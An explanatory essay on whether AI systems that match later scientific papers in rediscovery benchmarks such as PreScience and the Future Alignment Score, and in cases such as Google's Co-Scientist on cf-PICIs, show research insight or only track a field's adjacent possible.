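# Does rediscovering later scientific findings show research insight, or only a good sense of where a field is heading?

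## What a rediscovery test measures, and what the adjacent possible is

A rediscovery test measures how well an AI system can come up with ideas worth testing, the part of research that comes before any experiment. The tester picks a cutoff date in the past and gives the system only what scientists had published by then. The system proposes ideas, and the tester compares them with what scientists published after the cutoff date. An idea that matches a later finding counts as a hit.

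Rediscovery tests are attractive because the later literature works as an answer key, and research ideas are hard to grade without one. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: automatic measures of novelty and soundness are weak, and human experts are expensive and inconsistent.

The meaning of a high score is less clear. A field's next findings may be so close to what it already knows that a system could predict many of them just by following trends in recent papers. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this nearby region the adjacent possible, and much of the argument over these tests depends on how much of science happens there.

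### The steps of the test

The cutoff date must apply to both the documents the tester provides and the language model's training text, so that both predate the papers in the answer key.

Rediscovery tests differ most in what they give the system. Wang and colleagues supply up to five earlier papers and a research question, which they derive from a later paper after stripping out its key ideas. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on 98,000 recent AI papers. For each one, it gives the system the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that influenced that paper most, about three on average. *Reconstruction* (2026) supplies all the earlier work in a paper's bibliography. It also describes a related test, HindSight, in which the system draws on the wider literature from before the cutoff.

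These choices matter because a tester who selects the inputs already knowing the answer has done some of the research. Wang and colleagues measured how much the question alone contributes. An untrained mid-sized model scored 63.0 on their scale with the question and the papers, 62.6 with only the question, and 51.3 with only the papers. Nearly all of the guidance came from the question, which the later paper's human authors had worked out.

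Next the system writes its idea, as a structured proposal in the test of Wang and colleagues and as a title and abstract in PreScience. The PreScience prompt tells the model to predict a follow-up paper that builds on the background papers. It does not ask for the best idea those papers could support, so a model that generated a better idea that nobody was likely to write up would do better to leave it out. Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), a plain-language account from the institute that led the work, describes the aim as AI that can anticipate where a field is heading.

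A judge, usually another language model, then grades the result. In PreScience, it compares the generated abstract with the real one and gives a score from 1 to 10. Ajith and colleagues set the scale by showing the judge worked examples in which a related earlier paper scores 1, a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10, and the steps between change one aspect at a time. The judge's rankings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

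What counts as a hit depends on what the judge compares. PreScience and *Reconstruction* match each idea against one particular paper, and in *Reconstruction* the verdict is a plain yes or no. Wang and colleagues accept any later paper. Their software finds the ten later papers closest to the proposal, the judge scores each of them, and the proposal keeps the highest score:

FAS(P) = max s(P, p), taken over the ten retrieved papers p.

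FAS is the Future Alignment Score, P is the proposal and s is the judge's mark. Matching one designated paper requires guessing what a particular team did with particular materials, while the looser rule requires only one good match anywhere in a year of conference papers.

### One case: questions without answers

Ajith and colleagues print one PreScience case in full. The target paper, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 26 September 2025), addresses language models' familiar tendency to make up an answer when a passage does not contain one. The researchers looked for a sign that the answer is missing in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside it. They averaged the activations for questions that the passage could not answer and subtracted the average for questions that it could. This gave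 them a direction in the space of activations, and how far a new question lies along it serves as a score for unanswerability. They computed many such directions, at different points in the model, and kept the one that was most effective at making the model reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. Adding it strongly enough made the model decline to answer in 96% of cases.

The system being tested was given none of this, only six earlier papers. Three of them introduce sets of test questions, and the other three deal with what models represent about truth and about the limits of their knowledge.

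GPT-4o proposed a framework for sorting questions into those that are answerable, unanswerable or based on a false assumption. This had the right subject but lacked the central idea, and it scored 4 out of 10, roughly what the judge gives on average to a copy of one of the input papers. An agent built on the newer GPT-5 scored 9, far above its average of 5.86. It proposed that models represent answerability approximately linearly, that simple probes can read this representation, and that pushing the activations along the learned direction makes the model abstain. It even called its method "Answerability Directions".

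The five-point gap is not a clean comparison of the two models, because the agent could search the literature from before the target's date and its training data ran to the end of September 2024, a year later than GPT-4o's. The 9 is more interesting than the gap because, on its face, it means that a machine arrived at the central idea of a research paper a year after its own knowledge ended.

The input papers suggest a more modest account. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had already trained a linear classifier on a model's activations that could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, including on datasets it had not seen. They found the signal at the first word-piece the model generates, a detail that reappears in the agent's proposal. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had found linear directions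 for true and false statements, tested whether these carried over between datasets, and changed the activations to make a model treat false statements as true. Applying Marks and Tegmark's methods to the subject Slobodkin and colleagues studied gives most of the agent's proposal.

The agent lost at most one point for one difference between its proposal and the real paper. The proposal states that simple linear probes transfer across datasets. In the real paper, Lavi and colleagues tested a probe of this kind from Slobodkin and colleagues. On unfamiliar datasets, its success at catching unanswerable questions dropped by 30.2% on average, compared with only 7.4% for Lavi and colleagues' own direction. Part of the real paper's contribution was therefore to show that an encouraging earlier result was fragile, whereas the agent repeated that result as though it were its own finding. Nobody could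 have inferred the correction from six abstracts without running an experiment, which the agent did not do.

The agent still deserves some credit, because the six papers allow many combinations and GPT-4o chose a worse one. Lavi and colleagues also took much the same step as the agent, crediting Marks and Tegmark for the subtraction of averages and using the classifier of Slobodkin and colleagues for comparison. Anyone who considers the step too small to show insight in the agent has to explain whether it showed insight in the three people who published it.

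### Kauffman's adjacent possible

The phrase "adjacent possible" comes from chemistry and biology. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, starts with a box holding 1,000 kinds of organic molecule, which he calls the actual. When these react, some reactions will probably produce molecules that were not in the box. The adjacent possible is the set of new molecules that a single reaction can reach. Once some of those exist, they can react too, which brings more molecules within reach. On Kauffman's account, life on Earth went from a few hundred kinds of organic molecule to trillions by repeating this process.

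He adds a calculation to show why the starting point matters. A protein 200 units long, with 20 choices for each unit, can take 20^200 forms, or about 10^260. If all of the roughly 10^80 particles in the known universe had interacted in pairs every millionth of a billionth of a second since the Big Bang, and every interaction had produced a protein of this length, the total would be about 10^193. The universe would have to repeat its history at least 10^67 times to make each possible protein once. So almost everything that could exist never will, and what comes to exist depends heavily on what existed just before.

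Kauffman does not think the next step is easy to foresee. He imagines a mutation that makes a human heart sensitive to the tremors before an earthquake. Such a heart might be one mutation away, but no biologist would have put it on a list of things hearts could become. He suspects that nobody can write such a list, even in principle. In his talk *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) extends this doubt to technology, noting that the Romans had machines for hurling rocks but no notion of a cruise missile. The missile was many steps away from Roman technology, so it is a weaker example than the heart, which shows that something can be adjacent and still surprise everyone.

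Other writers applied the term to ideas. Steven Johnson borrowed it from Kauffman in his book *Where Good Ideas Come From* to argue that only certain ideas are possible at any given time, according to *The Ecology of Thought*, a review in The Chronicle of Higher Education. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) applied it to the small novelties of daily life and set out to test with data Kauffman's claim that each new thing opens the way to others. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) gives a broad definition that fits the debate about AI. The adjacent possible includes ideas, concepts and technologies that are one step from what exists, and that people can reach by modifying or recombining it. The paper models this as a walker on a network that grows new branches whenever the walker reaches a point for the first time.

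Patent offices label inventions with codes for their technical fields, and *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first patent to combine two codes as the moment when an adjacent possibility becomes real. The study finds signs of these combinations in the language of earlier patents. If scientific papers contain similar signs, a language model could probably detect them and score higher on a rediscovery test as a result.

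The analogy is weak in one respect, because a chemist can say what one reaction is, but there is no agreed unit for one step between ideas. The answerability paper looks like a single step from the six papers in the PreScience example, but it is several steps from the oldest of them alone, a 2016 collection of reading-comprehension questions. How adjacent a finding looks therefore depends partly on which earlier work the tester supplies.

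### Three things a hit might show

A successful rediscovery might show recall, where the system repeats an answer that leaked into its training text or the documents it could search. It might show extrapolation, which means predicting a field's next work from trends already visible in its papers. Or it might show research insight, the ability to find correct and valuable ideas that those trends would not have suggested.

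Testers have to rule out recall first, because a model can earn the same score by remembering a leaked answer as by discovering it. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a hypothesis generator whose model, in one run, may have been trained on some of the matching papers, and its developers could not tell memorization from prediction. The dispute about insight concerns the matches that remain after strict date limits and filters have excluded recall.

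Extrapolation and insight are harder to separate. In the answerability case, Lavi and colleagues note that other researchers had already found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness and a model's refusal to comply. Answerability was a plausible next step in that trend, so extrapolation is the simpler explanation for the 9. Other hits could still show insight, because a field has far more adjacent ideas than people to pursue them, and picking out a good one that nobody is moving towards would be insight even if it were only one step away. A hit shows only that someone else published a similar idea, not that the idea is correct or valuable.

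There are three views of what these tests show. The first is that rediscovery shows insight. Wang and colleagues take a close match with later papers as a sign that the model has captured directions that "later proved scientifically meaningful", though they call their score a surrogate for quality and not a complete measure of it. The second is that rediscovery tracks the adjacent possible, so a high score shows a good sense of where a field is going but is little evidence of whether the system could take the field anywhere else. The third is that insight and a good sense of where a field is going differ in degree, since human researchers also search close to what they know. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that this makes their search somewhat predictable and helps explain why Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus.

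## The case that rediscovery shows research insight

The case for insight begins with how rarely random guesses would match later papers. Suppose a field has 1,000 methods and 1,000 problems, so there are a million ways to apply one method to one problem. If the next year's papers cover 5,000 of these, a random pick will match one of them 0.5% of the time. If each idea combines two methods, there are about 500 million possibilities, and a random pick matches about once in 100,000 tries. Real proposals are more detailed than that. The GPT-5 agent in the answerability case, for example, matched the later paper on several points at once. A run of such matches is very unlikely to be luck.

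Trend-following is harder to rule out. Suppose that 100 of the methods and 200 of the problems are in fashion, and that 4,000 of the year's 5,000 papers apply a fashionable method to a fashionable problem. A system that picks at random from the 20,000 fashionable combinations will match a paper 20% of the time. That is forty times the rate of blind choice, and it requires no ability to tell which combinations are good. The size of the space therefore supports insight only when a system beats this kind of trend-following, and does so with ideas specific enough that few later papers could count as matches.

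### An answer key the system cannot influence

The second argument for rediscovery tests is that the alternatives are poor. One alternative is to let an AI system grade ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several Gemini-based agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' tournament ratings rose the longer the system worked. But the system was rating its own ideas, so the rise could partly reflect a closer fit to its own biases.

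Another option is to ask experts. On 11 of the goals, biomedical researchers ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each model an average of 2.5. The experts also rated its novelty 3.64 out of 5. They could judge novelty only against work they knew, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that the ratings are subjective.

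Later papers avoid both problems. The researchers who wrote them never saw the system's ideas, so confident prose could not have swayed them. In experimental fields, a published finding has also usually passed a test that has not yet been run on the system's idea. If the idea closely matches the finding, the experiment supports both.

The protection is incomplete because a language model usually decides whether an idea matches a paper. Wang and colleagues checked how much this matters by rescoring 300 of their test cases with a different judge. The three systems kept the same order, but the new scores for individual proposals correlated with the original ones at only about 0.7. The scores are therefore good enough for comparing systems, but not very reliable for deciding whether a particular idea matches a paper.

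### Training a model to match next year's papers

If rediscovery draws on a skill, a model should be able to learn it from one year's papers and apply it to the next year's. Wang and colleagues tested this with papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, training a model on 2,823 examples from 2024 and testing it on 819 from 2025.

For each 2024 paper, a language model rewrote the work as a proposal, as though nobody had done the research yet. It also wrote reasoning that led from the earlier papers to the proposal in three stages. It first looked for gaps in the earlier papers and ideas to borrow, and used these to form a hypothesis. It then designed a method, and finally planned the experiments. Wang and colleagues then trained open models to produce the reasoning and the proposal together.

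The Future Alignment Score measures a proposal's success by its best match among the later papers. The judge's instructions define 5 out of 10 as related work with some overlapping ideas, 7 as a very similar direction and 10 as nearly identical. On a scale of 100, the average for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 63.0 to 69.7. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 6.1 to 7.3 points, so chance is not a plausible cause. Two smaller models gained about three points each.

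Training on the proposals without any reasoning raised the larger model's score only to 65.1. Most of its improvement came from the staged reasoning, which suggests that it learned more than the style of a conference paper. It is less certain what else it learned, because the model that wrote the training examples had access to the finished paper. The reasoning in those examples therefore shows plausible ways to reach a known result, whereas a researcher has to choose an approach without knowing whether it will work.

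The average of 69.7 corresponds to a "very similar direction", which also falls well short of regular rediscovery. Some individual matches were closer. One test paper, *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traces a language model's ability to find facts in long texts to a small set of its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. The trained model proposed that such heads exist, called them "retrieval heads" and suggested removing them to see what a language model could no longer do. Its hypothesis scored 9 out of 10. Chain-of-Ideas, an older system that follows the development of ideas through series of related papers, proposed a different kind of attention head and scored 6.

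This match may be recall. Wang and colleagues divide papers by conference year, but researchers often post their work online long before the conference. The retrieval-head paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024, five months before Qwen2.5's release. The untrained model also used the term "retrieval heads" in its proposal, so the term probably came from the model's earlier training or from the material in the prompt.

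### Where the answer comes from

Nearly all of the guidance came from the research question, which is the result that fits the insight view least well. Wang and colleagues also scored each part of the proposal separately, and these scores show where the question helps most.

| Input to Qwen2.5-14B | Hypothesis | Method | Novelty claims | Experiments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 54.3 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 51.3 |
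| Question only | 65.8 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 62.6 |
| Question and papers | 65.8 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| Question and papers, after training | 71.4 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 56.7 | 69.7 |

Before training, the earlier papers added nothing to the model's hypothesis, which it drew entirely from the question and its general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues expected methods and experiments to be fairly predictable, because they draw so much from recent work, and hypotheses to be harder to predict. Instead, hypotheses scored highest and experiments lowest. The likely reason is that a good research question already contains much of its hypothesis. In one of the trained model's proposals, the research question is whether language models can reason better by choosing among diverse strategies, and the hypothesis is essentially yes, that searching over strategies improves performance.

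Even without the later paper's key ideas, the question identifies one problem, out of all those the earlier papers leave open, that was worth a research team's time and led to a publishable result. Choosing such problems is a large part of research taste, and the system does not have to do it here.

The papers-only score is a fairer measure of whether a system can find its own direction, and 51.3 is close to the level the judge defines as related work with some overlap. But the score may understate the quality of the ideas, because five papers can lead to many good projects, and a model that picks one nobody published in 2025 gets a low score however good the project is.

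After training, the model's score depended more on the papers it was given. When Wang and colleagues removed either the background papers or the papers on methods from the trained model's input, its score fell by about 6.6 points, roughly as much as it had gained from training. This is the best evidence in the study that the model learned to build on earlier work. But removing papers on benchmarks and experimental procedure lowered the score by nearly as much, 6.1 points, although these should contain fewer ideas to borrow. Some of the drop may come from giving the model fewer papers than it had seen in training.

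### Expert opinion and two experiments

Skill at matching later papers would matter more if it also produced better research. To test whether it does, Wang and colleagues asked graduate students who had reviewed conference papers to compare pairs of proposals addressing the same question. Three students judged each pair without knowing where the proposals came from, and the majority decided the result.

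Against proposals derived from real published papers, the trained model won 25 comparisons, tied 10 and lost 25. At face value, a fairly small model matched the researchers whose work it was meant to anticipate. On soundness alone it did slightly worse, with 21 wins, 11 ties and 28 losses.

The even split may mean only that the panel could not tell the proposals apart. The students agreed unanimously on only 11.7% of the pairs, while three people choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would all agree 11.1% of the time. A language model had also rewritten the human work as a plan, without the results that made it worth publishing. This supports the complaint that judging ideas by eye is unreliable, but it also weakens the most striking evidence that rediscovery shows insight.

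The comparison with the untrained model raises the same doubt. Training clearly raised the Future Alignment Score, but experts favored the trained model by just 31 to 26, with 3 ties. The confidence interval for its win rate runs from 41.7% to 66.1%, so the preference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also gave two high-scoring proposals to a coding agent, which carried them out with a little human help. The first, Strategy Search, has a language model attempt a problem using several kinds of reasoning, such as deduction, generalising from examples and listing every case. It then takes the answer from the kind whose attempts agree with one another most. It got 50 of 100 competition mathematics problems right, against 48 for a standard method that takes the most common of five answers. The reported gain of 4.17% is those two extra problems as a share of the standard method's 48.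 Strategy Search called the model about 14 times per problem, compared with five for the standard method. It did worse on a set of logic tasks, scoring 88% against 92%.

The second proposal was a method for merging several specialised versions of a model into one. Merging methods often discard some of each version's changes to the original model, and this one discards more in layers where the versions conflict. It scored 52.5% on school mathematics, compared with 48.0% for a method that discards the same share in every layer, but the two scored almost the same on science questions. TIES-Merging, an established method, did better on the mathematics and on image recognition but failed badly on the science questions.

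The trained model can evidently write proposals that work when someone tries them, not just ones that read well. But both gains were small. Wang and colleagues also implemented no low-scoring proposals for comparison, so their experiments cannot show whether a higher score makes an idea more likely to succeed.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

The best-known single case can be checked more reliably, because a laboratory had already tested the idea. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), which are stretches of DNA that can move from one bacterium to another. Such transfers help antibiotic resistance spread.

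A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a protein shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and usually a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own capsids but no tails. Each type of tail attaches only to certain bacteria, so the researchers wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached several species.

Their experiments showed that cf-PICIs use other viruses' tails. As the microbiology commentary *ay ay ay ai* explains, bacteria release the tailless capsids, which then attach to phage tails floating outside the cell. Those tails can come from bacteria of other species, which lets the cf-PICIs enter new hosts.

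Before publishing this, the researchers asked Co-Scientist, which could search the literature, how cf-PICIs could exist across bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to expand their host range, according to Gottweis and colleagues. Live Science reported in *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* that the answer took two days.

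In one respect this is a better test than those built on published papers, because the answer was not yet in print and leaked papers are hardly a concern. The team had held the result back because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Costa said the top hypothesis mirrored experimental results that had taken the team several years to reach. The team had pondered the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

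Co-Scientist's two days and the laboratory's ten years aren't directly comparable, because the laboratory had to run experiments to find out which explanation was true, while Co-Scientist only had to propose one. Co-Scientist could also start from everything the laboratory had published during those years.

The dispute centres on one of those publications, the group's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread in nature. New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* reported that Co-Scientist had received this paper. When it was published, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. The theft of tails was therefore already in print when Co-Scientist was tested, and the remaining step was to see that the supply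 of tails was much wider than the group had assumed.

New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have missed the apparent limit that had held the researchers back. Ignoring a false assumption is useful, and newcomers to a field sometimes succeed that way. But a system that overlooks limits will also overlook real ones, and we can't tell from one success whether Co-Scientist had a reason to doubt this limit or never considered it. The published summary of its hypothesis mentions diverse tails but not the meeting outside the cell, which was what had surprised the laboratory.

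Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and he credited the system with putting them together. That is a reasonable defence, since combining scattered results is ordinary scientific work and the people who knew this literature best had not quickly combined these. But the system's answer was still only one short step from a paper by the same laboratory, and the people who asked the question already knew that it had an answer.

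Penadés also replied, in an interview quoted in *ay ay ay ai*, that Co-Scientist's four other hypotheses all made sense. His group had never thought of one of them and has begun working on it. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five highest-ranked hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. If experiments confirm the idea that was new to the group, it will be better evidence of insight than the famous match, because neither the 2023 paper nor the researchers' own thinking had pointed to it.

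### What the insight view has to assume

Treating rediscovery as evidence of insight requires assuming that matching what people did next is a fair stand-in for quality. Many researchers already assume something like this. Ajith and colleagues observe that evaluators increasingly use the prediction of future papers to assess how well systems generate ideas and choose hypotheses.

Rediscovery can reasonably be treated as evidence of research insight if published ideas are better on average than ideas in general. They should be, because researchers risk months of work on the ideas they choose and reviewers reject many of the results. That assumption is safest in cases like the stolen tails, where an experiment had confirmed the answer. It is weaker for the Future Alignment Score, which compares a proposal's plans with those of a later paper without checking whether the paper's conclusions are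 correct.

A match with later papers is an imperfect stand-in for the quality of an idea, because a poor idea that is popular will find a match and an excellent idea that nobody pursues will not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream and incremental work, and they expect a model trained only to maximise it to drift towards the mainstream. Using the best single match instead of the average over nearby papers gives some protection against generic proposals, since a vague idea in a busy topic may resemble many papers without closely matching any. It does not help an idea that is ahead of its time, because the score counts only matches within about a year, and Wang and colleagues estimate that important ideas in biology or mathematics can take five years or more to spread. They consider the score unsuitable as the only goal for a system meant to produce transformative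 ideas. The Einstein Test is about such ideas, and checks whether a model limited to the physics before Einstein could reach relativity.

The interpretation of one of their comparisons depends on the assumption. With Qwen2.5-14B, AI-Researcher, a system that generates many ideas and ranks them, scored 55.3 and Chain-of-Ideas scored 60.8, while the same model with a simple prompt scored 63.0. The elaborate systems may produce worse ideas, or they may produce more original ones that nobody published in 2025. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a general measure of quality. Their expert comparison might have helped to decide between these explanations, but it did not include proposals from either system.

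## The case that rediscovery tracks the adjacent possible

On the opposing view, matching later papers mainly shows that a system can predict what researchers will choose to do. A field publishes the findings its members were able to reach, wanted to pursue and had the money to pursue, which are a small part of what was possible. The objection combines three arguments, and a test that avoids one may still be open to the others.

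### Good ideas that nobody pursued

A good idea that nobody takes up counts as a miss in a rediscovery test. *HindSight* (2026), for example, sets the cutoff date at June 2023 and searches the next 30 months of papers. An idea that matches none of them may be wrong or merely untried.

The problem is familiar in literature-based discovery, an older field that looks for overlooked links between published findings. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* lists it among the weaknesses of splitting the literature at a date. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* explains that such splits assume scientists will discover some of the hidden knowledge soon after the inference becomes possible.

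For example, generator A makes ten proposals that follow current trends, and scientists later publish six of them, so it scores 0.6. Generator B also makes ten, but scientists publish only one, so it scores 0.1, even though five of the others would succeed if somebody tested them.

B still has more to add. Other people were about to produce A's six hits anyway, so a laboratory that adopted them would gain some lead time at best. Even if A's other four proposals all succeeded, A would offer four results that nobody else was going to produce, while B offers five. The score also can't identify B, because a generator with one lucky hit and nine worthless ideas would get 0.1 too. Only experiments could tell those two apart, and the appeal of using later papers was that it required no experiments.

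In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a program called Word2vec on 3.3 million abstracts. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Chemical formulas are words in these abstracts, so the researchers could measure how close each formula was to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some formulas were close to it even though no abstract had ever mentioned them together, and the researchers treated those formulas as predictions.

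They then repeated the exercise with 18 cutoff dates between 2001 and 2018. On average, a material from the top 50 predictions was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a random material not yet considered for that use.

Of the top five predictions from the abstracts published before 2009, one, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, appeared in print as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is among the best now known. Two others took about eight or nine years to appear. Nobody had studied the last two by 2019, and Tshitoyan and colleagues point out that they contain toxic or expensive elements. The same list therefore scores zero out of five after one year, one after five years and three after ten. Toxicity and expense are sensible reasons to leave a material alone, but they do not show that the prediction about its physics was wrong.

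### Inputs chosen with hindsight

The second argument is that the system's input reveals part of the answer. One sign of this is that Wang and colleagues' model scored well from the research question alone. A paper's bibliography reveals less, but the paper's authors chose those few dozen works after they knew what their idea was. A researcher working before the paper existed would have had to pick them out of the whole literature.

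*Reconstruction*, which supplies such bibliographies, describes its test as a controlled stress test of how well a system understands literature, not as a measure of open-ended idea generation. It says that success at generating new ideas must be measured by novelty, feasibility and real-world impact instead of match rate.

Hindsight can also help people who believe they are working from the literature alone. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked fish oil to better blood circulation, while another described Raynaud's syndrome as a circulation disorder. He proposed that fish oil might relieve the syndrome, and a clinical trial later supported him. His method of joining two separate literatures through a shared term became the model for literature-based discovery.

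However, the method needs someone to choose the two literatures, and most pairs lead nowhere. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Swanson had Raynaud's syndrome. He also had frequent migraines, the subject of his second well-known hypothesis. He knew where to look from his own experience, not from an algorithm's analysis of the text.

Later systems had even more help, because their developers tested them on Swanson's discoveries and knew there was a link to find. *Literature-based discovery*, a critique of these evaluations, says that developers usually test only against a few confirmed discoveries that earlier methods had already found. A system can easily become tuned to those few cases.

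Tests that rank every candidate avoid most of this problem. Tshitoyan and colleagues chose the property, but they gave the program no hint about which materials to connect with it. Their test still rewards guessing which materials people will eventually study.

### Predicting people

If a field's next findings depend on who works in it, information about those people should improve the predictions. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) tested this on the same materials data. Their results are the main evidence for the third argument.

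They built a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. A program then takes random walks through the network. Each walk starts at a property such as thermoelectricity, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to a random author or material from that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. A walk might go from thermoelectricity to a physicist who studies it, and from her to a compound she once examined for a different purpose. She is well placed to wonder whether that compound is thermoelectric, and the walk links the compound to thermoelectricity through her.

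Sourati and Evans removed the authors' names from the finished walks and trained a model on what remained, treating each walk as a sentence. The model therefore never ranked people, but people had influenced which materials appeared near which properties in the walks. It had less information about content than Word2vec because its training data left out all the other words in the abstracts.

For three energy-related properties, the model's precision (the share of its top 50 predictions that came true) was on average about 100% higher than the content-only method's. For predictions of which existing drugs might treat each of 100 diseases, it was 43% higher. The largest gain was for COVID-19, where 38% of the 50 drugs the model picked from pre-2020 papers had entered trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10% for the content-only method. Sourati and Evans describe gains of up to 400%, but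 a rise from 10% to 38% is an increase of 280%.

One of the successful picks was the hormone progesterone. Hardly any papers linked it directly to coronaviruses, but walks often passed between the two through virology, immunology and research on sex differences in disease. Two trials of progesterone followed, partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19. The model had picked out 75% of the papers from 2015 to 2019 that the trial researchers cited.

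The network could also predict who would make a discovery. On average, 40% of the 50 researchers it ranked highest published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material within a year, compared with 20% for photovoltaic materials. Sourati and Evans worry that such a system could be used as a "scoop-machine" to overtake the scientists whose next steps it predicts.

They also measured how much the researchers who study a property overlap with those who study a given material. Discoveries tended to come sooner when the overlap was greater. The relationship was strong for the energy materials and COVID-19 but weak for other diseases. In the journal version, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, the correlation was significant for 67 of the 100 diseases and averaged only −0.18 among those.

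Including authors in the walk explains only part of the gain over Word2vec. A version that avoids authors and moves between materials also beat Word2vec by a wide margin, perhaps because vague words in the abstracts had misled the older method. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*. They reran two of the tests many times, with and without authors, while varying the number of walks. Precision rose and then fell as they added walks. They could identify the best number only once they knew the later discoveries, so they also tried a rule for choosing it in advance.

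| Share of top 50 predictions that came true | With authors | Without authors | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectrics, number of walks chosen in hindsight | 83.0% | 64.2% | 6.6% |
| Thermoelectrics, number chosen in advance | 79.0% | 58.0% | 6.6% |
| COVID-19, number chosen in hindsight | 52.0% | 44.2% | 8.9% |
| COVID-19, number chosen in advance | 37.4% | 33.8% | 8.9% |

Knowing about the authors clearly helps with thermoelectrics, but forecasts made without that information still achieve most of the improvement over random choice. For COVID-19, the advantage of knowing about the authors shrinks to 3.6 points when the forecaster cannot use hindsight, and the confidence intervals overlap. Predicting a field is partly predicting what its researchers will do, as the third argument holds, but these results do not show that it is only that.

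The definition of a discovery also strengthens the argument. A material counts as a new thermoelectric once an abstract mentions it alongside a thermoelectric keyword, and a drug counts as a discovery once it enters a COVID-19 trial, even if it then fails. Both definitions depend on scientists deciding to investigate something, so even a model with no information about individual scientists is learning to predict what scientists will study.

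The test also leaves out much of what the field later found. Between 2001 and 2018, scientists linked 3,720 more materials to thermoelectricity, but Wu and colleagues could score only 828 of them because the rest were missing from the candidate pool, which came from papers published between 1996 and 2000. High precision within that pool shows success at connecting things already under study.

### Avoiding the crowd

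Sourati and Evans also reversed their method to look for promising ideas that researchers were unlikely to reach. They gave each material two scores. The plausibility score measures how close the material is to the property in a content-only model like that of Tshitoyan and colleagues. The other score measures distance from people by counting the steps through the author network between the material and the property. A parameter β, ranging from −1 to 1, controls how the two scores are combined. Negative values favor ideas close to the experts, zero ignores the experts, and positive values favor ideas far from them, which Sourati and Evans call "alien" hypotheses.

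As β rose, fewer of the predictions turned up in later papers, and most of those that did took longer to appear. The alien settings would therefore score worse on a rediscovery test. To check whether the ideas were also worse, Sourati and Evans used scores based on scientific theory, which don't depend on anyone having studied the material. For thermoelectrics they used a computed power factor, one component of how well a material performs. For drugs they used the distance between the drug and the disease in networks of interacting proteins. Such scores were available for about 45% of the properties.

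As the predictions moved away from the ideas scientists would pursue, the number of matches fell sharply around β = 0, but the theoretical scores held up until nearly 0.4. If scientists always pursued the most promising ideas, the scores should have fallen as fast as the matches. In the cases Sourati and Evans examined, the average score rose above that of the discoveries scientists had published. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where the ideas were promising but people were unlikely to find them, and Generator B would belong in that range.

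Nobody tested the alien hypotheses in a laboratory, which weakens this result. A material can have a good computed power factor and still be impossible to make, and experts may have avoided such materials for that reason.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to AI research. The original distance measure was of little use there, because machine learning researchers publish so widely that two steps through the network connect nearly everything. Artiles and colleagues instead broke 16,068 papers on language models into reusable building blocks. They trained one model to estimate which blocks fit together in a paper and another to estimate whether any group of existing authors had the background to combine them.

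In a rediscovery test, researchers used only papers from before 2025 to rank all 1.14 million combinations of three blocks, and kept the top 10,000. When they ranked by fit alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance.

Almost all of the score came from the field continuing to do what it was already doing. Of the 762 hits, 733 were combinations that had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The list caught 72% of the repeated combinations from 2025 but only 2% of the 1,411 new ones, where random choice would catch nearly 1%. The repeats are not worthless, because a paper that reuses three familiar blocks can still contain a new result.

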